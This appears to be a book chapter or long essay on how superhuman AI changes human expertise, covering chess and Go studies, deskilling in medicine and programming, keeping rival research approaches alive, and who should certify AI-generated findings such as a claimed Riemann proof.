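*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the Go program KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo chose the move it rated best, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the professional's 49%, the professional's move scored 97 out of 100. The study used only the first 60 moves of each game.

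The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. The researchers defined a game's novel move as the first one that made it different from every previous game in their records. Before 2016, novel moves were about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

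Several results suggest that players didn't improve only by memorising the programs' moves. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, though by then 99% of games had left all known sequences. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. The study compares periods and has no data on how anyone trained, so it can't rule out other causes of the improvement.

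*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) has better evidence of cause, because chess computers reached different players at different times. They went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but spread in the Soviet Union only after 1989. The working-paper version covers more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million tournament games between 1970 and 2000. Western players improved once they could buy the machines, and Soviet players began to catch up after 1989. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) gives the gain as roughly 11 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A player rated 11 points above her opponent can expect to score about 51.6% of the points in their games.

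Early chess computers were more useful opponents for people playing white. Players improved more with the white pieces, as we would expect if the computers caused the improvement. Only players weaker than the machines available at the time benefited. Players with few tournaments nearby gained the most, since they had few human opponents.

Players who trained with computers became worse at exploiting blunders, because computers don't make the careless mistakes that tired people do. A referee who learned to review papers by reading only AI-written ones might likewise be worse at catching human errors.

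### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Players usually learn from engines by studying the engines' moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead searched for ideas inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that accompanied particular plans. They kept the patterns that another AI system could learn from examples and that contained information missing from human games. Then they made puzzles from positions that illustrated each pattern.

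Four leading grandmasters each tried 12 or 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried the same number of new puzzles based on the same ideas. The reported percentages imply that together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterward. Each grandmaster improved by between 6 and 42 percentage points.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn left the enemy king more exposed, so in one line of play White could safely trade the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" when he saw it. He had found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on this theme, and he found it in two of the next four.

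This is good evidence that people can learn from a system far stronger than they are, even when the system can't explain itself in words. It is weaker evidence about how much they learned. No comparison group practised without seeing the solutions, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and a "correct" answer meant AlphaZero's answer. The grandmasters apparently failed to learn one idea, which involved valuing space above material. They also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, perhaps out of habit.

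### When the human partner stopped helping

Kasparov hoped that people and machines would play better together than either did alone. In 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match of "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

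In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov thought they won because they were better at directing their programs. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary, computer-assisted and engine-only tournaments, and concluded that engines made players' traditional abilities obsolete.

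Correspondence chess is the longest test of such partnerships. Players have days to choose a move and may use engines freely. They used to be able to win by large margins. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, according to the essay *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Its author, the former correspondence champion Jon Edwards, won a North American event with nine more wins than losses as late as 1996.

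The 33rd world championship final lasted from November 2022 to August 2025. The *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), written by an official of the game's federation, records 126 draws and only ten wins. All ten wins came about because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the tournament. The ten players who received those wins shared the title. Six others also went unbeaten but missed out because their games with Dronov had ended in draws.

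Edwards, who had won the previous final, still thought he contributed something. In American Chess Magazine (2023), he described choosing openings that lead to fixed pawn structures and long manoeuvres, even when the engine rated the position exactly equal. He was looking for positions in which a plan might matter more than calculation. He also gave up his favourite defence as Black because it was too risky against opponents with engines.

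There is no clear year in which human partners stopped adding strength to chess engines. In a 2014 freestyle tournament, human-machine teams won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42, though those totals aren't adjusted for how many of each took part. By the early 2020s, differences between the human partners barely affected results in top correspondence chess. This doesn't prove that the partners add nothing, because everyone in those tournaments is a person with an engine, so the results don't compare these teams with engines playing alone. And if perfect play leads to a draw, even improving on the engine's choices may not win any games.

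Organisers of engine tournaments avoid endless draws by starting games from unbalanced positions, as The Spectator Australia notes. Matches between engines alone and engines with human partners, played from such positions on equal hardware, would show more clearly whether people still help. The existing record and the medical trials described earlier give little support to the assumption that adding a human partner always improves a superhuman system's performance.

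### How people beat a superhuman Go program

A machine can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that people can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won 973 of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched much more deeply than is needed to beat the best humans.

The attacking program beats KataGo by getting it to surround a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo's stones then form a ring, which the attacker gradually surrounds from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A competent amateur would see the danger. The attacker plays Go badly in general, and amateurs can beat it.

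People could copy the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of such rings to its training, including new ones that online players found. The improved program beat the original attacker every time. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others by training new attackers:

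- **Training on known examples:** One new attacker used a larger ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched very deeply. A different attacker won 91% against a slightly older version, with less search, by inducing it to give away two stones for nothing.
- **Repeated attack and defence:** The researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81% of games against it after less than 5% as much computing as the defender's training had taken.
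- **A different kind of neural network:** It too lost to attackers that used rings.

The defences made attacks harder, especially when the defending program searched deeply, but none stopped every new attacker. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. Training only against an opponent with the same weakness is unlikely to expose it.

KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was accurate, but it was weak evidence of how KataGo would play in games with these rings, because ordinary opponents rarely create them. A research system could have a similar weakness on an unusual kind of molecule. A researcher exploring new chemistry might run into it by accident, and there would be no lost game to reveal the error.

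The episode is less reassuring for human experts than it may seem, because people found the original weakness by training another program to look for it, with as many games as they wanted. But once the program had found it, Go players could see what was wrong, describe it to one another and suggest further examples, which they could do only because they still knew how to play.

### Doctors and programmers without the machine

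Endoscopists look for growths in the bowel with a camera, and AI systems can now point out suspicious ones on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 Polish specialists had performed without AI in the three months before four centres introduced it and in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each specialist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

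If AI caused the whole decline, unaided examinations missed adenomas in about six more patients per hundred. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the colonoscopies were not randomly assigned. Differences in patients or season between the two periods may have contributed to the decline.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after they lost it. Almost none of the gain from 31.9% to 36.3% remained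 once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had performed the colonoscopies.

Only a few doctors took part, and three of the less experienced ones performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Still, the results for the experienced group are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, whereas the Polish study estimated a 31% fall for adenomas. The two studies measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. On this evidence, lasting damage to experienced doctors' skills is possible but far from established.

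Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors. Those who had used the assistant scored 17% lower and, on average, hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster.

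The way people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it:

| How they used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the code writing | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
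| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 24 minutes | 86% |

The programmers chose these approaches themselves, and only a handful followed each one, so the better learners may have just asked better questions. Yao describes a school mathematics experiment that avoids this problem because the researchers controlled the assistance. Ordinary access to ChatGPT raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades by 17% in exams taken without AI. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades and did not harm exam results.

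People can also keep skills they gained with AI after they lose access to it. Yao cites a study of call-centre workers who, when their AI assistant broke down, still handled chats faster than they had before they first used it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, warns that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because companies' usage records don't show what people can do without AI, and experiments test small groups for short periods.

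### Why science is harder to protect than chess

Chess and Go players can immediately compare a move with the engine's choice, and the rules never change, so they can correct hundreds of mistakes in a week. A chemist may wait months to learn whether she or the AI system was right, and by then she may be working on a different problem. She will probably learn from a superhuman system more slowly than a Go professional does.

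Players also have a strong reason to stay good, because people pay to watch them. Carlsen draws an audience even though a program on a phone could beat him, since people want to see what a person can do. Drug designers lack this incentive, because patients don't want a drug more when a human designed it. Even with an audience, some experts may lose heart. Lee Sedol said after his defeat that AlphaGo had made him realise he must study Go more, but he retired in 2019, saying that AI could not be beaten.

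Most importantly, chess tournaments ban engines, so a player who trains with one all year finds out what she has learned when she competes without it. Yao looked for the effect of such a ban among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that doesn't effectively restrict AI. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users with no link to two elite contests that ban AI, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slightly slower improvement, about 18 fewer rating points. Among those who had qualified for the contests, he found no clear loss. For recent entrants to one of the contests, a bigger shift towards AI-like practice was associated with better team scores.

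Yao thinks the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, select people who use it to practise and exclude those who rely on it instead of practising. The pattern is consistent with this, though the signs he relied on could also reflect ability. It suggests that a scientific field can allow AI in training if it regularly tests people without AI.

Testing experts without AI carries risks that chess tournaments don't. A hospital that switches off its AI to keep its doctors in practice may miss a cancer. It could instead test them on recordings of old colonoscopies with known findings and compare their results from year to year. A chemistry department could ask its students to predict the outcomes of unpublished reactions before they see the AI's answers. Both exercises should include some cases that the AI got wrong, because the field will need people who can recognize the AI's errors.

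## Keeping rival research approaches alive

A department of skilled chemists can miss a discovery if all of them work on the same idea, even though each may have chosen it because it was the most promising one available. A community sometimes does better when a few of its members work on an idea that looks less promising. Philosophers call the spread of researchers across different approaches the division of cognitive labour.

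### Why someone should work on the worse idea

Suppose ten groups are looking for a catalyst. Approach A has a 70% chance of working and approach B has a 30% chance. These chances are independent of each other and don't depend on how many groups work on each approach. If all ten groups choose A, the chance of finding a catalyst is 70%. If some choose A and others choose B, the search fails only if both approaches fail. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, so the chance of success rises to 79%.

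In practice, an approach's chance of success depends on how many groups work on it. If five groups working on A have only a 50% chance of success and five working on B have only a 20% chance, an even split succeeds with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.60, which is worse than putting everyone on A. But moving a single group from A to B might still help. The tenth group on A adds little because the other nine have already tried the obvious experiments, while nobody has tried the obvious ones on B.

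| Groups on A | Groups on B | Chance A works | Chance B works | Chance at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.706 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Moving one group from A to B lowers A's chance of success by 2 percentage points. B's 8% chance matters only in the 32% of cases where A fails, so it adds about 2.6 points, for a net gain of about 0.6. The gain would disappear if both approaches relied on the same mistaken assumption, because they would then fail together.

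It is less clear why any group would choose B. The philosophers Philip Kitcher, in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), and Michael Strevens, in "The Role of the Priority Rule in Science" (2003), suggested that competition for credit gives some groups a reason to. Scientists give most of the credit to whoever succeeds first, so each group working on a crowded approach has only a small chance of earning it, and some groups will prefer an approach that is less likely to work but has fewer rivals.

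With the figures in the table, competition isn't enough to get a group to try B. When ten equal groups work on A, each has a 7% chance of being first. A group that switched to B alone would win if B worked and A failed, and perhaps half the time if both worked, which gives it about a 5.3% chance. It will therefore stay on A, although the community would gain if it moved. The community gains from the move if the group has more than about a 6% chance of making B work, but the group itself gains only if that chance is above about 11%.

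### How sharing results can end a search too early

Kitcher's solution also requires some scientists to pursue theories they think are wrong. Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), looked for a way to keep two approaches alive among scientists who always pursue the one they think is better.

He imagines four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works but not whether a new one is better. They put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but each of them gets a result that is 1.5 times as likely if it is worse. When all four share their results, their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all now think the new treatment is probably worse, so nobody tries it again, and no further evidence can correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had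 seen only her own result, she would still have been about 56% confident that the new treatment was better and would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated larger groups:

1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of confidence that the new method is better.
2. She uses whichever method she thinks is better and records how well it works. Only results from the new method tell her anything, because everyone already knows how good the old one is.
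3. She updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.
4. The group repeats this until everyone has gone back to the old method, or everyone is more than 99.99% confident in the new one.

Zollman set up the simulation so that the new method was the better one, and ran it 10,000 times for each size of three kinds of network. In a cycle, each researcher sees only her two neighbours' results. A wheel is a cycle in which one member is also connected to everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. Cycles settled on the better method most often and complete networks least often, though complete networks were much faster. He also tested every possible network of three to six researchers, and again the groups with fewer connections tended to be slower but more accurate.

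This happens because a run of unlucky results reaches more people in a well-connected group. After disappointing results from the new method, about four times as many researchers switched away from it in a highly connected network as in a sparse one. In a sparse network, someone usually hasn't heard about those results and keeps using the new method, so it can still produce better ones.

Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that extreme starting beliefs keep a method in use much as limited communication does, because a few bad results don't change researchers' minds. But when he combined the two, the group never reached agreement.

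### How narrow the finding is

These simulations are not a good enough reason to tell scientists to stop reading one another's papers. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran them with a wider range of assumptions. Zollman had assumed that the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, which makes them extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage fell below 2% when the new method worked 51% of the time and vanished at 52.5%.

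Larger groups also gained little from communicating less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle always found it but took 1,977 rounds. Less communication therefore helped noticeably only when a few researchers with little data were comparing methods of nearly equal quality.

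Rosenstock and colleagues point out that these are also the conditions in which researchers most need one another's data. They would rather let everyone see all the results and have some researchers keep testing the less promising method, or have the whole field demand more evidence before dropping a method. But they accept Zollman's broader conclusion that a community needs a period of disagreement before it settles. Zollman (2025) now reports no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

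### When everyone consults the same few models

Researchers who rely on the same AI system can converge without talking to one another. Suppose ten laboratories each have an ambiguous early result about approach B, which is better than its rival. Working alone, each laboratory has a 30% chance of misreading its result and giving up on B. If they make these mistakes independently, the chance that all ten give up is about 1 in 170,000. Now suppose they all send their data to one AI system, which has only a 10% chance of misreading the evidence. Each laboratory is now much less likely to make a mistake, but there is a 10% chance that all ten give up on B.

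Real laboratories read the same journals, so their mistakes aren't fully independent and the contrast would be smaller. Using several AI systems would help less than one might expect, because their errors are correlated too. As in Zollman's example, a mistaken rejection of B can still last, because only someone working on B would produce evidence that the rejection was wrong.

Cutting communication between laboratories would not prevent this, because the shared judgement comes from the system they all consult. The remedies that Rosenstock and colleagues prefer would still work. A laboratory could keep testing B for a fixed period whatever the system advised, and the field could require more data before abandoning an approach.

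AI might also make the problem rarer. If robotic laboratories and automated analysis produce much more data on each approach, researchers will more often settle on the better one regardless of how they communicate. The risk is greatest in small fields with slow or expensive experiments, where one misleading result can influence everyone for years.

### Illusions of understanding

In a scientific monoculture, one family of methods, questions or models crowds out the rest. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI tools can both produce monocultures and keep scientists from noticing them.

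Messeri and Crockett describe four roles that scientists have imagined for AI. An Oracle reads the literature and suggests hypotheses. A Surrogate supplies data that are hard to collect, for example by answering surveys in place of people. A Quant analyses datasets too large or complicated for people, and an Arbiter reviews papers and predicts which findings will replicate. They cite experiments in which people trusted AI more for tasks that, like most scientific work, seemed objective, needed careful analysis or came with a heavy workload.

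Scientists who trust the tools in this way may fall for three illusions. The first is an illusion of explanatory depth, in which they think they understand something better than they do. The second is an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which they think they are considering every testable hypothesis but are considering only those the tools can test. For example, psychologists who can run a thousand questionnaires a day on simulated participants might forget about questions that require watching how a family behaves at dinner. The third is an illusion of objectivity, in which they think a tool has no point of view, although it reflects those of its developers and its training data.

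On this account, more accurate models won't remove the risk. Even if a simulated participant answered every questionnaire exactly as a person would, researchers still couldn't observe how it behaves at dinner. Messeri and Crockett don't oppose all use of AI in research, but they add that people may trust tools even more readily as the tools become more humanlike.

The argument about exploratory breadth seems the most convincing, because it applies even if the tools make no mistakes. How far it applies depends on what the tools can do, since an AI system that controls a laboratory can test more kinds of hypothesis than one that only reads text. Messeri and Crockett described a risk and did not measure whether science had narrowed.

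### A study of 41 million papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues tried to measure this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), which covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and checked a sample of its decisions against experts' labels. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

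Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI were expected to lead their first project after 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for those who didn't. Teams that used AI were smaller, mainly because they averaged 1.99 junior members instead of 2.89.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with software that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew equal-sized batches of AI and non-AI papers, found the centre of each batch, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for AI papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

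Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Some pairs that didn't cite each other were very similar, which suggests that people were doing overlapping work without knowing it. Yet the papers that followed from a single AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those that followed from a non-AI paper. The narrowing appeared across the whole collection, as researchers gathered around the same subjects, rather than in the work that followed from each AI paper. The best predictor of where researchers gathered was how much data was available. A subject's popularity, earlier impact and funding made almost no difference.

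Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI caused any of this. Scientists who adopted AI may already have been more ambitious or better funded, though the advantage remained among people with similar early careers. The career analysis also counted anyone who had published at least one AI paper as an AI user, so publishing more could by itself make a scientist look like an adopter. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, a scientist with 50 papers would have about a 39% chance of qualifying, and one with five papers about 5%.

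The 4.63% figure compares two groups of papers and doesn't mean that science as a whole has lost that share of its topics. AI could hardly have caused such a loss while it featured in fewer than 1% of papers. Part of the gap may come from wording, since abstracts that mention neural networks will look somewhat alike whatever their subject. Most of the period studied came before language models. The results for papers since 2023 point the same way, but Hao and colleagues treat them as preliminary.

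*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favourable. It finds that research using AI is more novel on two measures and has more impact in the short and long term, though the results depend heavily on how researchers use AI. Work that adapted AI to the needs of a particular field did well on both novelty and citations. The two studies can both be right, because a paper may be new compared with everything before it and still resemble many others published in the same year.

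### Remedies and what they cost

Using models from more than one company is the easiest remedy but one of the weakest, because those models share so much training data. Systems that work in different ways, such as the AI and physics-based models that weather services run, offer better protection, but someone has to keep paying for a system that is usually less accurate. Heidari and Mohseni propose publicly governed or open models for science, so that the design choices of a few companies don't determine which questions are easy to pursue. This would make the models' influence on research more accountable, but it wouldn't guarantee variety, because a thousand laboratories that adapt the same open model will all inherit its blind spots.

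Funders can pay people to work on unpopular approaches. Heidari and Mohseni want funders to manage their grants as a portfolio that keeps a wide range of questions open. In the catalyst example, a funder could make it worthwhile for one group to move to B. Most of this money will appear wasted, since the group on B fails 92% of the time. Someone also has to decide which unpopular ideas deserve support, and many are unpopular because they are bad. In the 1990s, reviewers repeatedly rejected Katalin Karikó's grant applications for research on messenger RNA, which later led to Covid vaccines and a Nobel Prize. Reviewers presumably also rejected many proposals that would have led nowhere.

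A funding lottery spares reviewers from guessing which unlikely idea will succeed. Since 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one for its Explorer Grants. Reviewers check that a proposal is viable and potentially transformative, and the council then draws at random from those that pass. A lottery would be particularly useful if reviewers relied on the same AI systems and therefore preferred the same proposals. However, some excellent applicants lose by chance. A lottery also can't help if the applicants all got their ideas from the same system, because the draw is limited to the proposals submitted.

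Adversarial collaborations, such as the test of two theories of consciousness, let supporters of a minority view help design the decisive experiment. But they take years to organise, need a rival camp that still exists, and are better at testing an alternative fairly than at producing one.

Some researchers could work without AI. They would be slower, and colleagues and journals might still steer them toward the approaches the systems tend to recommend. Enforcement is also difficult because, as Heidari and Mohseni note, nobody can see whether a researcher formed her own view before she asked an AI system. An easier option is to ask a sample of researchers to write down what they would work on next, then have them choose again after consulting the systems. If their choices are much more alike after the consultation, the field has direct evidence that the systems are narrowing it.

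Finally, people can tell AI systems to pursue minority hypotheses. This requires a far smaller commitment than a human career, but a system may stop too soon, as the research agents did in tests by Kirgis and colleagues. An agent assigned to a minority hypothesis should therefore have a fixed budget and a prewritten rule for what result would justify stopping.

A company could also make its system recommend B to one chemist in ten. That might be good for chemistry, but the tenth chemist would be getting advice that was worse for her career. She should at least know about it, and once she knew, she could keep asking until the system recommended A. In medicine, exploring may mean giving some patients the less promising treatment, so doctors should do it only in trials with the patients' consent.

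### Whether capable AI could widen the search by itself

Heidari and Mohseni concede that the evidence of narrowing concerns current tools, and that more capable systems might compensate by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. There is a good case for expecting this. An AI agent doesn't need a permanent job or a prize, so it has no reason of its own to avoid an approach that is unlikely to work. An organisation that runs a thousand agents can assign a hundred of them to approach B and benefits whichever approach works, so it isn't deterred by the gap between 6% and 11% that kept the lone group on A.

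But the organisation running the agents has to want a variety of approaches. A company that sells AI to individual researchers earns money by giving each of them the best available answer, and each researcher wants the approach most likely to succeed for her. Neither is paying for variety across the field. A public funder might pay for that variety if it ran the agents itself.

A system also cannot vary assumptions it has no way of identifying. KataGo never found its own weakness by playing against itself, and a research system that generates a hundred alternatives may likewise leave the same mistaken assumption in all of them. New kinds of measurement can help by contradicting an assumption that nobody thought to question. Hao and colleagues want AI systems that help scientists gather new types of data instead of only analysing existing data. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*,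 a page about their project, similarly calls for systems "tuned to surprise".

Researchers could test whether a system widens the search by training one only on medical literature published before 1980 and asking it for rival explanations of stomach ulcers. It would be weaker than 2026 systems because it would have much less to learn from. But its developers would know that the right answer was bacteria, and they could count how many proposals a laboratory would have to test before reaching it. A funder could have afforded to test five proposals, but a system that ranked bacteria four hundredth would have been little help, even though its list included the right answer.

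## Deciding who may hold the power to certify

A funder that pays for several rival approaches still needs someone to declare which has worked. Even if an AI company becomes better at this than any university, giving it the role would mean letting it judge its own product.

### Knowing better and having the right to decide

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund considers an old argument that political questions have better and worse answers, that some people know the better ones, and that those people should therefore have power over everyone else. His reply to the would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund accepts the premises but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow.

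He thinks that people may hold power over others only if every reasonable person subject to it could accept the justification, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. If a country gave university graduates extra votes, other citizens could reasonably object that graduates may know more economics but may also share a prejudice that nobody has noticed. People could object in the same way to an AI system that outscores every specialist, because an excellent record can hide a flaw. The Go program KataGo had such a record before someone found that it could be beaten by surrounding its stones in a ring.

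Certifying a finding is a milder power than governing, because nobody has to believe a certified theorem. Estlund's objection therefore matters most when people can't avoid the consequences of a certification, as when officials approve the water that a town's residents drink.

In "What Is the Problem with Experts?" (2001), the social theorist Stephen Turner described two difficulties that experts create for liberal democracies. Citizens are supposed to debate as rough equals, but they can't if most of them are unable to assess what experts tell them. The state is also supposed to be neutral between opinions, yet it pays for experts and acts on their views. Turner's answer depends on how experts win acceptance. Physicists have produced results that people outside physics can see, so the public has in effect agreed to believe them. He worries more about experts whose only audience is the officials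 who act on their advice, because the public never accepts or rejects them. An evaluator of AI systems would be in this position if only a regulator read its reports.

John Danaher extended Estlund's objection to cover machines in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). Algocracy is his term for government that relies on algorithms to make or shape decisions. He argued that public decisions lose legitimacy when the people subject to them can't understand how they are made or take part in making them. He considered having people review the algorithms, or using technology to improve people's abilities, but doubted these remedies would be enough. His worry applies more to an AI system that decides whether a drug trial is convincing than to a Lean proof, which anyone can recheck.

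One reply is that institutions can earn legitimacy by doing their job well, which the political scientist Fritz Scharpf called output legitimacy. Few voters could assess a central bank's economic models, but many accept its power over interest rates if prices stay stable. Similarly, an AI system that made fewer mistakes than journals over ten years of certifying findings would have a strong claim to continue.

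A good record is a reason to let a body keep the power to certify, but only if outsiders can count its mistakes. Suppose a body certifies 1,000 findings and 50 are wrong. If other scientists retest only 20, chosen at random, they will find about one error, and the body will look much better than it is to anyone who compares that one error with all 1,000 findings. People also need a way to remove a certifier if its record gets worse. A central bank, for example, answers to a legislature that can change its powers.

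### Seven candidates

The table gives a rough assessment of who might certify findings that AI systems produce.

| Candidate | Independence | Competence | Access to the system | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory that owns the model | Poor: it profits from a favourable verdict | High | Full | Its board and shareholders |
| Journals | Good if editors and referees declare their interests | High, but referees are scarce and slow | Whatever the authors supply | Publishers, or readers who stop relying on them |
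| Learned societies | Good, though some members work for AI companies | High, but with few staff to do the checking | By request | Their members |
| Public laboratories | Good towards companies, weaker towards governments | High if they can recruit against company salaries | Full for their own models, by agreement for others | Whoever funds them |
| Open communities of checkers | Mixed: many volunteers, some company money | High for formal proofs, low for experiments | Not needed to check a formal proof | Nobody, but anyone can start a rival |
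| Regulators | Good in law, but open to lobbying | High for medicines, low for pure mathematics | They can demand it if the law allows | Legislatures and courts |
| AI systems | Poor if they share errors with the system they judge | High on familiar questions | Up to their owners | The companies that run them |

The laboratory has the best access but also the strongest reason to approve its own results, so it should supply the evidence and leave certification to others. No other candidate is strong on every criterion, which is a good reason to divide the work. For a new drug, an outside laboratory could repeat the company's analysis, while a regulator that the legislature can overrule decides whether doctors may prescribe it.

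A certifying body can have a conflict of interest even if it doesn't own an AI model. Weinreich calls it absurd that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded First Proof, a project in which mathematicians evaluated proofs by those companies' AI systems. The project's directors took no pay, but some of the money went into research grants for the referees. Because all three rivals contributed, the referees had little reason to favour one of them, but they may still have had a reason to judge AI-generated mathematics leniently in general.

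### How independent was the check on the Riemann proof?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good test of independence because its author had an obvious interest. Levent Alpöge works for Anthropic and had used a version of Claude unavailable to the public. He announced the proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. The News International's *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery* (2026) put the company's value at $1.8 trillion.

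According to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*, Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said the obvious cynical explanation was false. Anyone who did hope the proof would lift Anthropic's share price would soon have been disappointed. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* that the shares fell to $76 the following Tuesday, about 8% below their initial price of $83. The fall isn't evidence of anyone's motives, but outsiders could check the proof without knowing them.

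They checked it with tools that Anthropic didn't control. The Lean and Mathlib communities applied four criteria that the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, had published on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have chosen the criteria to suit a proof that had just appeared. Anthropic's rivals also had strong reason to look for a mistake, and anyone who found one would have become famous.

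The checkers had financial ties of their own. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the certificate. According to its *About* page, its supporters include the Sloan and Simons foundations and the financier Alex Gerko, who gave it $5 million in 2025 and the same amount to a new Mathlib Initiative. Harmonic, a company that sells AI for mathematics, is another donor. In July 2026 the FRO received its largest donation ever, from Amazon, whose cloud-computing business employs the FRO's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura. Amazon had agreed by late 2024 to invest a total of $8 billion in Anthropic.

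Lean's developers also benefit when AI companies succeed with it. The FRO's history of Lean lists results by Anthropic and OpenAI as milestones, and a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is great publicity for the language.

These ties matter much less here because people with no connection to Amazon wrote some of the checkers, and anyone can run them. The ties would disqualify the FRO if the public had to take its word for the result. Donors are more likely to influence which tools the FRO builds and which projects it helps first.

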